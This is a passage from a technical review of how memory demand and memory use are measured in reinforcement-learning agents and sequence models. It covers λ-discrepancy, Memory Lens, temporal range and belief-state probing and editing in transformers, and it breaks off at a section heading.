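Allen and colleagues' λ-discrepancy can detect hidden state even when the hidden states are unknown. It compares two ways of estimating an observation's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after it. The first averages the total rewards that actually followed the observation. The second adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, an estimate that is accurate only if the next observation contains everything relevant from the past. The parameter λ blends the two methods, with λ = 1 giving the first and λ = 0 the second.

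Suppose a memoryless agent in the T-maze turns north two thirds of the time, and a correct turn earns 1 point. It earns an average of 0.67 points after a north sign and 0.33 after a south sign, and the first method gives these values. The second method estimates the value of each sign from the corridor that follows. The corridor looks the same after either sign and has an average value of 0.5, so it gives both signs 0.5. The two methods' estimates differ by 0.17 for each sign.

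Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is always zero when each observation reveals the state. They also prove that if any memoryless policy produces a discrepancy, almost all of them do. An agent that turns north exactly half the time is an exception, because both methods give 0.5 for each sign.

Some tasks need memory but produce no discrepancy under any memoryless policy. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and must choose between up and down. Up is correct if the colours belong together, as red and pink do. Neither colour alone gives any information about the correct answer, so every observation has an expected reward of zero by both methods. Giving the agent one bit of memory with a random update rule almost always produces a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues' analysis suggests that tasks like Parity Check are rare.

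The discrepancy can also appear when an agent doesn't need memory. Suppose the goal in the T-maze is always to the north, and the sign shows only whether it is worth 1 point or 2. An agent that always turns north acts optimally without remembering the sign. But the first method assigns the two signs values of 1 and 2, while the second assigns both a value of 1.5. The discrepancy shows that the past would improve the prediction of reward, but not that it would improve the choice of action. Doubling the rewards also doubles the discrepancy without changing how many bits the agent needs.

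As Allen and colleagues note, the discrepancy doesn't show what to remember. To find out, they gave the agent a memory and adjusted the memory's update rule to reduce the discrepancy. In small problems, agents that then learned with this memory earned more reward. They used the same idea to train large recurrent networks on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man and two sizes of RockSample. On all four, the networks did significantly better than similar networks trained only for reward. However, the theorems assume that both value estimates have settled, and they haven't while a network is still learning.

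### The measures side by side

These measures respond differently to some small tasks. The eight-way junction is a T-maze with eight exits and a sign that points to one of them. TMC is the count made by hand.

| Task | Control demand | TMC | Longest horizon | Best success rate without and with memory | λ-discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, turn at step 10 | 1 bit | 1 | 11 | 50%, 100% | Yes |
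| T-maze, turn at step 100 | 1 bit | 1 | 101 | 50%, 100% | Yes |
| Eight-way junction, turn at step 10 | 3 bits | 1 | 11 | 12.5%, 100% | Yes |
| Parity Check | 1 bit | 2 | 3 | 50%, 100% | No |
| T-maze, sign shows only the size of the reward | 0 bits | 0 | None | 100%, 100% | Yes |

Only the gap between the two success rates ranks these tasks in the same order as control demand. A gap in reward also depends on the size of the rewards. If a wrong turn gave no reward and a correct one gave very little, that gap would almost vanish, although an optimal agent would need just as much memory.

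### Building tasks with a known demand

One can design a task so that its memory demand is known and adjustable, instead of measuring the demand of an existing task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* using what they call the memory demand structure, a set of moments, past or present, whose observations and actions predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. If several sets qualify, the researchers choose the one with the fewest or the most recent moments.

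They then calculate how many bits each moment contributes and write the result as a polynomial, in which the coefficient of xᵏ is the contribution from k steps ago. In a T-maze where the agent turns at random seven steps after seeing the sign, the reward depends on whether the turn matches the sign. Neither the sign nor the turn predicts the reward alone, but together they provide one bit. Whichever of the two one learns second seems to provide the whole bit, so Wang and colleagues average over both orders:

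½ + ½x⁷

Wang and colleagues average the polynomials over all the steps of a task. In their eight-step T-maze, this reduces the coefficient of x⁷ to 1/16. A longer corridor makes the coefficient even smaller, although the agent needs the sign just as much. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of moments, because 20 moments can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. They therefore consider the calculation practical mainly for synthetic tasks.

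In one family of these tasks, each observation is a number between 0 and 1. The first k numbers are random, and each later one is the sum of the previous k, keeping only the part after the decimal point. The agent earns a point for predicting which of eight equal intervals the next number will fall in. Since it can see the latest number, it has to remember the k − 1 before that. The polynomial assigns 3/k bits to each of the k numbers, so the total is always 3 bits, the information needed to name one of eight intervals. This total measures how much the past contributes to the next prediction, but not how much the agent has to remember to keep making predictions.

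Wang and colleagues trained several types of memory network on these tasks with two learning methods, and performance fell consistently as k rose. With simple sums, basic recurrent networks did about as well as LSTMs or slightly better. When the rule added the squares of the numbers instead, LSTMs did clearly better. Difficulty therefore depended on the type of calculation as well as the number of observations to remember.

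Another family delays each reward by k steps. Predicting the next reward then requires remembering what happened k steps earlier, but the best action still depends only on the current state. Wang and colleagues introduce the memory demand structure as the history needed for optimal decisions but formally define it in terms of prediction, and this example shows that the two can differ. In a simple task of this kind, performance fell with longer delays even though the control demand was zero, and networks with memory did no better than networks without it. Performance did not fall consistently in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this task is naturally robust to delayed rewards.

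### Do larger environments need wider networks?

One might expect a larger environment to require more memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) made a small check of this idea in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. The paper proves that a hypothetical AI agent in a sealed room would not seek influence outside it, assuming that modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

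One study used a public leaderboard of agents for the OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks. For each of ten tasks, it chose the smallest network, measured by its widest layer, among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. It then compared this width with the number of variables that describe the environment's state.

| Environment | State variables | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
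| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Networks were generally wider for larger environments, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But network width could differ by a factor of four between two environments with the same number of variables, as the last two rows show. The networks were the ones people had submitted, so narrower ones might have worked as well. Tao and colleagues found that widening a network improved learning on one masked task even though the task stayed the same, which gives designers a reason to use more width than the task requires.

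Width is also a poor measure of memory, because a network without recurrent connections carries no information from one step to the next, however wide it is. Its width affects how complicated a rule it can apply to the current observation. Cohen and colleagues present the check as preliminary and inconclusive evidence. As a next step, they propose comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would test their assumption more closely.

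## How can one tell how much memory a trained agent uses?

Neither a task's memory demand nor the size of an agent's memory determines how much memory the agent uses. The agent may leave most of its memory unused. One early method measures memory use from only a recording of what the agent saw and did.

### Inferring memory from behaviour

In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) measured how much the past reveals about an agent's current action beyond what the current observation reveals. The agent must have some kind of memory if the past reveals anything more, and could be purely reactive if it doesn't.

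Let A be the current action, X the current observation, and Zₖ everything that happened k steps ago (the observation, action and reward). The contribution of that step is

Mₖ = I(A; Zₖ | X, Z₁, …, Zₖ₋₁)

Mₖ is the number of bits that Zₖ adds about the action for someone who already knows X and the steps in between. Suppose a T-maze agent always follows the sign and reaches the junction ten steps after seeing it. At the junction, M₁₀ is 1 bit and every other Mₖ is zero. If the agent turned the wrong way one time in ten, M₁₀ would be 0.53 bits.

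Dann and colleagues prove that

M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + … ≤ log₂ K

where K is the number of memory states in any agent that behaves this way. The past can reach the current action only through the memory state that the agent brings into the current step. It therefore can't reveal more about the action than the memory state does, and a memory with K states can't carry more than log₂ K bits.

The bound covers only memory inside the agent. The sum is zero for the agent in the two-lane T-maze that keeps to the lane matching the sign. It would also be zero for many of the artifacts that Martin and colleagues describe.

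The individual contributions may not show which observation the agent used. If the sign appeared again three steps before the junction, M₃ would be 1 bit and M₁₀ would be zero, even if the agent relied on the first sign. Averaging over time can also make memory use look small. In an 11-step episode where only the turn depends on the past, the average is 0.09 bits per step. Dann and colleagues show that the bound still holds when restricted to situations that the history and current observation identify, such as being at the junction, where the sum is the full 1 bit.

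With limited data, an agent can appear to use memory when it doesn't. If a certain history occurs only once in the recordings, the action that followed it seems perfectly predictable. Dann and colleagues therefore replaced each recorded action with a random one, drawn according to how often the agent took each action overall, and recalculated the contribution. They did this 100 times and accepted the original result only if it was at least as high as 95 of the 100 values. The random actions don't depend on the current observation either, which makes them harder to predict than the real ones, so the test may miss weak memory use.

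The method has been applied to networks trained on 49 Atari games. Each network saw the last four frames, so it had a perfect memory of three past frames. In 10,000 recorded playthroughs per network, the use of those earlier frames differed sharply between games. The method treats each distinct screen as a separate symbol, so it doesn't suit camera images. It also can't detect memory that an agent would use only in situations missing from the recordings.

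### Information that the agent needs only later

Memory Lens can also undercount because it analyzes one action at a time. Li and colleagues show this with a robot that briefly sees two independent cues, each with two possible values. One cue indicates which side to grasp an object from, and the other indicates where to place it. The robot waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it.

| Stage | Information the past adds about the current action | Memory the robot needs |
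|---|---|---|
| First wait | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Grasp | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Second wait | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Placement | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Afterwards | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The robot waits in the same way whatever the cues were, so one cannot infer the cues from its behaviour during the waits. Memory Lens never gives more than 1 bit, which implies at least two memory states, but the robot needs four.

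Li and colleagues define the minimal recurrent behavioural memory as the least memory that reproduces a fixed expert. To find it, they work backwards from the last step. Two histories can share a memory state if

- they end in the same observation and the expert would choose its next action with the same probabilities after both
- any action and observation that could follow both histories leads to two longer histories that can also share a memory state

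The required memory is the entropy of the resulting groups, given the current observation. The second condition ignores continuations that are possible after only one of the histories. If the robot will see the placement cue again before needing it, that observation will distinguish the histories, so the robot can forget the cue in the meantime.

No smaller memory works because, if an agent reproduces the expert, any two histories that leave it with the same observation and memory state belong in the same group. The agent must act the same way after both, and if the same actions and observations follow, its memory states will match again. The two histories therefore satisfy both conditions at every later step. The groups are also a usable memory, because the current group, the latest action and the new observation determine the next group. The update rule may change from step to step, so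 the agent can track time without using memory and doesn't face the difficulty in Ivanov's counterexample.

The grouping is not always unique. Suppose three histories are equally likely, and the second can share a state with either of the others, but the first and third can't share a state. The best memory groups the second history with either the first or the third, which takes 0.918 bits instead of the 1.585 needed to separate all three. Li and colleagues can search for the best grouping in small problems, but the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of histories grows.

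### Comparing a network with the minimum

To measure how much trained networks store, Li and colleagues built networks whose only memory was a code, usually with 16 possible values. They could then calculate the code's entropy by counting how often each value occurred. Before measuring the size of a network's memory, they checked that it contained the required information, because a network that had lost the cues would otherwise appear to use memory efficiently.

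In the robot task, networks that passed this check carried about 2 bits during the first wait, which the task required. During the second wait, when 1 bit was enough, networks with ordinary training carried 1.38 bits in one set of runs where the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. In T-mazes with a one-bit sign, networks that passed the check carried between 1 and 1.5 bits along the corridor.

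Some training methods left a larger excess. Li and colleagues also trained some networks to predict the expert's later actions, which helped them learn to remember the cues over long waits. When this extra training continued to the end, the networks carried 2.14 bits during the second wait. Part of the excess was information about where the object had started, which helps in predicting the arm's exact movements. When the team removed the random variation in starting position and trained new networks, the excess fell from 1.16 to 0.23 bits.

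Networks may also keep information because training gives them little reason to discard it. The task that shows several bits asks for one of them only at the last step. At that step, networks that had seen two or three bits still carried an average of 1.91 or 2.69 bits, respectively, although about 1 bit was enough. These figures measure how much information the networks stored, which may be more than they used.

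The method works only if the code is the network's sole memory. When Li and colleagues let a network keep an ordinary recurrent state as well, the code appeared to carry only 1.06 of the 2 bits the task required, because the rest were in the recurrent state. In another case, a robot arm's position differed by about 2 centimetres depending on the placement cue.

An impossibly small memory can reveal a flaw in the test. In an early version of the robot task with camera images, the networks carried nothing in memory during the second wait but still chose the right place in recorded demonstrations. The camera was taking each picture one step late, so the picture showed where the expert was placing the object. But this check isn't reliable. When the team deliberately leaked the cue to 80 networks through small changes in the object's apparent height, only one combined a correct choice with a suspiciously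 small memory. The others that chose correctly still held enough information in their codes, relevant or not, to look normal.

### How far back an agent looks

Another approach measures how much an agent's outputs change when its past inputs change slightly. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch summarise the result as an average lag. For a window that ends at step T,

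temporal range = Σ wₜ (T − t) / Σ wₜ

where wₜ is the strength with which a small change in observation t would affect the agent's later outputs, averaged over those outputs. Technically, it is the average size of the derivatives of those outputs with respect to that observation.

If an observation from one step ago has weight 3 and one from nine steps ago has weight 1, the range is (3 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 4 = 3 steps. The range is an average, so it can be 3 steps even when, as here, the observation from three steps ago has no influence.

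The paper checks the measure on Copy-k, a task in which the agent must output what it observed k steps earlier. If only the final output counts, only one weight is above zero and the range is exactly k. The results were quite different for trained networks, which copy at every step. GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and LEM and LinOSS are newer recurrent designs.

| k | GRU | LSTM | LEM | LinOSS | Formula for perfect copying at every step |
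|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.4 |

The paper attributes the high values for LEM and LinOSS to components of these networks that change slowly. But the last column, which follows from the definition, shows that even perfect copying gives a range well above k. The formula measures every lag from the end of the window, including when the affected output came earlier. If an agent copies perfectly at every step, the range is

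(T − k) / (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1))

The paper's settings list a window of 32 steps, which gives 7.7 for k = 1. The measured ranges mostly rise with k, so they can help compare tasks, but they aren't literal counts of steps. Many of the networks failed to learn the longer versions. At k = 5, none of the four types scored above 0.65 out of 1, so their ranges may not match the task.

The range also does not measure how much the past matters. If every past observation had a millionth of its former influence, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and the range would stay the same. Because the method tests only small changes, it can also miss a firmly stored bit. A T-maze agent may store "north" so securely that a slightly altered sign does not change its turn, even though a south sign would reverse the turn.

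### Using more memory than the task requires

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested the agents with shorter histories. At each step, they rebuilt the network's memory from only the last m observations, with m between 1 and 64. This helps show whether an agent's performance depends on what it remembers.

CartPole is a useful case because the current observation shows nearly everything the agent needs to balance the pole. The paper's text gives inconsistent figures for this task, but its tables contain the following results:

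| Network | Score with full history | Temporal range | Window with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.998 | 1.9 | 1 observation |
| LSTM | 0.960 | 9.6 | 1 observation |
| LEM | 0.989 | 9.9 | 4 observations |
| LinOSS | 0.914 | 12.4 | 64 observations |

LEM and LinOSS came to depend on a history that the task hardly requires, so memory use can exceed control demand. The LSTM, by contrast, performed best without past observations. They still affected its actions, since its average score across the windows was about a quarter below its best. The ranges probably exaggerate how far back these networks' memory went, since a network that used the observation from two steps ago at every step would also have a range of 9.9.

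A drop in score doesn't prove that the agent was using the missing information, because rebuilding the memory can put the network in states it rarely encountered in training. For example, larger LEM networks trained on Copy-3 scored 0.97 with 14 observations but 0.84 with seven, although four observations contain everything the task requires. On Copy-10, by contrast, the score fell from 0.98 with 18 observations to 0.05 with nine because the nine no longer included the one to copy.

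In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of unnecessary memory use. They built pairs of video games that differ only in whether the screen shows everything the agent needs. They calculated what share of the total influence on the agent's value estimates came from each part of an episode. Unlike Temporal Range, this calculation includes the current observation.

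In every fully visible game, the influence was spread across the whole episode, although it should all have come from the latest observation. This can do harm because an unusual observation may disturb the agent's choices long after it stops being relevant. Wang and colleagues measured this spread in value estimates, which can change without changing the action the agent ranks highest.

*Effective remembrance*, a measure from *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), compares a language model's predictions with and without the earlier part of a text, so it isn't restricted to small changes in the past. Recurrent models that failed on texts longer than those they were trained on were strongly affected by words far back. In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025), Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues instead estimate how many numbers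 a model must carry forward to produce its outputs. The estimate can be far lower than the number its memory has room for, but it doesn't show how many bits those numbers contain or how far back the information comes from.

### Several measures of one maze

Suppose both signs in the T-maze are equally likely, the turn comes ten steps after the sign, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn and nothing for a wrong one. The table compares an agent that follows the sign with one that always turns north. It also includes Task Memory Complexity, from Chen and colleagues, and the reward gap that Tao and colleagues measure.

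| Measure | Follows the sign | Always turns north | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Lens, at the junction | 1 bit | 0 bits | How much does the past reveal about the current action? |
| Minimal recurrent behavioural memory, in the corridor | 1 bit | 0 bits | How much must any agent remember to behave like this one? |
| Temporal Range, for the turn alone | 10 steps | None | How far back are the observations that influence the action? |
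| Task Memory Complexity | 1 item | 1 item | How many past observations must an optimal agent keep? |
| Reward gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much can memory add to the average reward? |

The last two rows are the same for both agents because they describe the task. None of these numbers shows how a network represents the sign. Finding that out requires decoding the network's internal state.

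## Do trained networks build the internal states the theory predicts?

A network's behaviour may not reveal how it stores the past, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They use a probe, a simple model fitted to recover a known quantity from them. If the training data come from a process whose hidden workings are known, they can calculate the correct belief state after every history and test whether a probe can recover it. Most of this work uses networks that only predict sequences.

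### A fractal inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of symbols (tokens). At each position in a sequence, a transformer has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to this list.

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, both labeled A, B and C. Suppose that at each step it stays in its current state 70 percent of the time and moves to each of the others 15 percent of the time. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with equal probabilities should give state A a probability of 0.60 after seeing one A and 0.73 after seeing two.

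Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the belief to another point, and the points that can occur form a fractal. Shai and colleagues took the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer for every possible input and fitted one linear map for all of them:

belief ≈ W × activations + c

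The map turned the activations into a close copy of the fractal, although the network had never seen the hidden states during training.

A map from 64 numbers might fit some patterns by luck, so the researchers ran several checks. A map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they paired the activations with beliefs from the wrong inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

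But Mess3 leaves a simpler explanation open. The network has to produce next-token probabilities anyway, and the beliefs can be calculated from them. With the probabilities above, the chance that the next token is A is 0.26 + 0.22 × (the belief in state A).

A second process rules this explanation out. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but an observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

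The network represented these beliefs separately. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of beliefs with the distances between the correct beliefs, and found an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) When they compared the distances between representations with the distances between next-token probabilities instead, R² was only 0.31. However, the probe could recover the full set of beliefs only from all the layers together. The final layer needs only the next-token probabilities, so it can lose distinctions that don't affect them.

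The theory does not require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The success of a linear map is therefore a discovery about what training tends to produce.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule works one step at a time, with each belief computed from the one before. A transformer instead uses attention, which adds up contributions from all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do under this constraint. It can start from the long-run average and add a separate correction for each token:

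approximate belief = average + Σ (belief given that token alone − average)

In the Mess3 example, seeing an A raises the probability of state A by 0.267, and this correction shrinks to 55 percent of its size with each further step. After two As, adding the corrections to the initial probability gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147, or about 0.75, close to the exact probability of 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum reaches 0.93, while the exact probability levels off at 0.82.

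In one-layer transformers, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched this approximation rather than the exact beliefs. The attention weights also shrank by the predicted factor. The layer's next component, which processes each position separately, then reshaped the fractal to match the exact beliefs.

The theory also predicted when this would fail. Each step multiplies a correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.4, this factor is −0.2. It is negative because the process usually leaves its current state, so evidence for state A now is evidence against it one step later. A single attention unit, or head, can't produce a correction whose sign alternates like this, because attention weights can't be negative. In such cases, transformers with one head learned an incomplete set of beliefs and predicted worse, and adding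 a second head solved the problem. Correctly predicting this failure is better evidence for the theory than a good fit alone.

The evidence comes from one family of processes and very small networks. The match was close when each state emitted its own token 20 to 60 percent of the time, and gradually worsened outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues do not establish exactly how the last component corrects the approximation.

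A transformer can consult every token in its window, so finding a belief in it doesn't show that it has reduced its memory to that belief. A recurrent network has no such window, so to predict each next token as well as possible, its state must contain everything the past reveals about the whole future, as Shai and colleagues note. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that next-token training gives transformers no comparable reason to compress the past.

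To fix this, they train the transformer's final-layer state so that a small additional network can predict the next such state from the current one and the next token. If this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the state must be sufficient for predicting the whole future, because one can read the next token's probabilities from the state, use the token to compute the next state, and repeat. The theorem guarantees that the state is sufficient but not that it is minimal, so the state may also contain irrelevant details.

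### Separate beliefs about separate things

For realistic data, a single belief about everything would require far more numbers than a network has. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, an observer can instead keep a separate belief about each, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers hold one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They combined the outputs of five processes into a single token, from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to show that the token had five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. A joint belief would have needed 135. The main network was 120 numbers wide, too narrow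 for the full joint belief, but networks of width 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs about the five processes, because an observer who suspects that a token is noise should give it less weight as evidence about all of them. Separate beliefs are no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though when the noise was heavy they slowly added more dimensions later. A network can therefore spend part of its training with a simpler state than optimal prediction requires, and it might keep that state if training stopped early.

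In these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the probabilities of that part's next symbol. So the experiment shows how networks arrange their predictions, but it can't show whether they keep information that matters only later.

*Beliefs in feedback* extends the test to agents that influence each other. In its main experiment, one agent has three hidden states and the other has two, and each agent's output determines which rules the other follows next. The paper proves that if an observer sees everything the agents exchange and starts with independent beliefs about them, those beliefs stay independent. Representing the beliefs separately takes five numbers here, instead of the 11 a joint belief would need.

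A transformer trained on the agents' outputs learned separate beliefs, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. But when the agents swapped roles, the probe reached at least 0.83 even on an untrained network. The sequences were only eight steps long, and even random weights pass on enough information about the inputs for a probe to use. Training still made a large difference in the role-swapping case, raising R² to at least 0.998.

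The paper also tested whether the network uses these beliefs. The researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one from another sequence, left the belief about the other agent unchanged, and compared the network's new prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for the new pair of beliefs. The replacement closed about 98 percent of the gap between the old prediction and the correct new one. Moving the belief only halfway toward the replacement produced the prediction for the halfway belief, which suggests that the network had learned a general relationship between beliefs and predictions.

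Because these edits were made in the final layer, just before the output, they show that the next prediction depends on the beliefs, but not that the network uses those beliefs to work out later ones. The edits were also less successful in two pairings that included a different kind of two-state agent. Three of the four edits closed only 69 to 90 percent of the gap, and the fourth left the prediction 41 percent further from the target than before. The paper doesn't explain why.

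In another experiment, the transformer saw only one agent's outputs. An observer then can't track the two beliefs separately, because the hidden symbols link them, so seeing less can require a larger internal state. For one pair of agents with five states each, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the exact beliefs rose from eight with everything visible to about 22. In trained networks, the average rose from 16 to about 27, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The theory predicted the direction of the change better than the sizes, since with everything visible the networks used about twice as many dimensions as the beliefs required.

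### Evidence from language models

The processes in these experiments have few states, and the networks were trained only on them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested general-purpose language models on unfamiliar processes. The study used six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and 40 processes, 30 of them from process families designed for the study. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters from one process, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", and the models had to work out the rules from the prompt. Their predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

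After that point, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs from the best layer with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs failed. Where the beliefs contained more information than the next-token probabilities, the activations did too, by an amount consistent with the theory. In Mess3, where the beliefs and next-token probabilities are equivalent, there was no difference.

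For most processes, the largest Qwen model predicted about as accurately as someone who knew the rules but could see only the last few letters. Its activations often contained enough information for better predictions than it made, so a probe can find information that the model's output doesn't reflect.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the activations that the probe had identified. Some edits left the predictions about as accurate, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is evidence that the models use this part of their activations. But the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and some of the results were weaker or absent in the smallest model. Strings of random letters are also very different from ordinary text.

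Ordinary text is hard to use for such tests because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added an artificial hidden state. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea altered its activations in one of eight ways, which slightly changed its choice of words. The eight settings formed a ring. At each token, the setting stayed the same 95 percent of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the setting at each token.

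The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, much lower than in the simpler experiments. A probe identified the current setting 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for random guessing.

A comparison network, trained on text where each of the same eight settings could change to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the words typical of each setting, and only about 0.08 from knowing how the settings follow one another. The 0.08 difference disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at text before the first change of setting, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

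The network had nevertheless learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each setting, using only text before the first change, and compared how well all 2,520 possible circular orders fitted the eight averages. The true order fitted best. The R² may be low because the hidden setting matters little in this text, since each token carries only a little evidence about it and the network has many other features of language to learn.

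### States that can be read but not changed

A probe can recover information that a network never uses. One way to test whether the network uses it is to change the activations to represent a different state of the world and check whether the predictions change to match. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) did this in two environments, using transformers of the same size.

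The first environment was the board game Othello. Players take turns placing pieces, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour. The network sees only the list of moves and predicts the next one. The researchers also created simpler versions where pieces never change colour, where players can place a piece next to any of their own, or where both rules apply. In the second environment, Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and the network predicts the next view from a row of up to 128 light sensors.

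The researchers edited the colour of one piece or the position of one disc in three ways:

- They changed the activations just enough for a linear probe to read the new state.
- They changed the activations in many small steps, guided by a nonlinear probe.
- They trained a separate network to calculate activations from the state of the world, and overwrote one layer with its output.

They scored each edit using only the parts of the prediction that should change, from −1 if these still matched the original world to +1 if they matched the edited one. They counted an edit as a success if it scored at least 0.4 and also made the whole prediction sufficiently more accurate.

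| Environment | Accuracy of linear probe | Linear-probe edit | Nonlinear-probe edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, place next to own piece | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, place next to own piece, no colour changes | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no colour changes | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 sensors | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
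| Rayworld, discs sometimes vanish | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 sensors, larger discs | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

A probe read piece colours perfectly in one version of Othello, but the network trained on that version was the hardest to edit. Pieces in this version never change colour, and the normal placement rule makes every game fill the same checkerboard, so a piece's square determines its colour. A probe can therefore recover every colour from which squares are full, even in an untrained network. The trained network doesn't need to represent colour separately from position, and editing its supposed representation of colour has no effect.

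Brodjian and colleagues explain this with causal states. A network needs to keep only the distinctions that affect its predictions, and these may be coarser than the full state of the world. On this account, more complicated rules leave fewer shortcuts that predict as well as tracking the board does.

The explanation fits the checkerboard game well, but it doesn't easily account for the version with free placement and no colour changes. Colour still affects which moves are legal in that version, and the researchers tested only edits that should change the legal moves. Yet all three methods failed when they used one probe or map for the whole game. Overwriting worked, with a score of +0.86, only when the researchers fitted the map for a single point in the game. Without colour changes, the network may not have to build a board, because it can use the list of moves to look up who placed each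 piece. The causal states specify what information the network must have available, but a transformer can leave some of that information in its window until it is needed.

Successful overwriting in Rayworld didn't show that the network tracked the discs' positions either. In Othello, edits worked best in the middle layers, where the network seems to have condensed the moves into a representation of the board. The Rayworld network had no such point, and overwriting began to work once the activations contained a rough version of the next view, so the edit was probably supplying part of the answer directly.

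A nonlinear probe could locate the discs in an untrained Rayworld network almost as well as in a trained one, except in the version where discs sometimes vanish for up to 12 frames. In that version, the network needs memory to keep track of a vanished disc's position, and the probe did clearly better on the trained network.

If a network keeps only the information it needs for prediction, a task that requires more information should make it keep more. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by showing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network had to form its internal state before learning the next viewpoint, then predict the view from that state alone. With eight sensors, the result for the linear-probe edit rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and the result for the nonlinear one rose from −0.07 to +0.42. The improvement was smaller with 128 sensors.

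The improvement disappeared when the last part of the network could also consult the whole history. The viewpoints varied just as much, so accurate prediction still required the same distinctions between histories, but the network no longer had to fit them into one state. Producing an editable state therefore required both a greater predictive demand and a bottleneck, which recurrent networks have by design and ordinary transformers lack.

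Whether an edit works also depends on how researchers make it. In *Beliefs in feedback*, edits worked reliably only with a map fitted from beliefs to activations. A probe maps activations to beliefs, and reversing one sometimes picked out parts of the activations that varied with the belief but had little influence on the output. A failed edit may therefore mean that the network doesn't use the state, or that the researchers changed the wrong part of the activations.

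### Agents trained by reward

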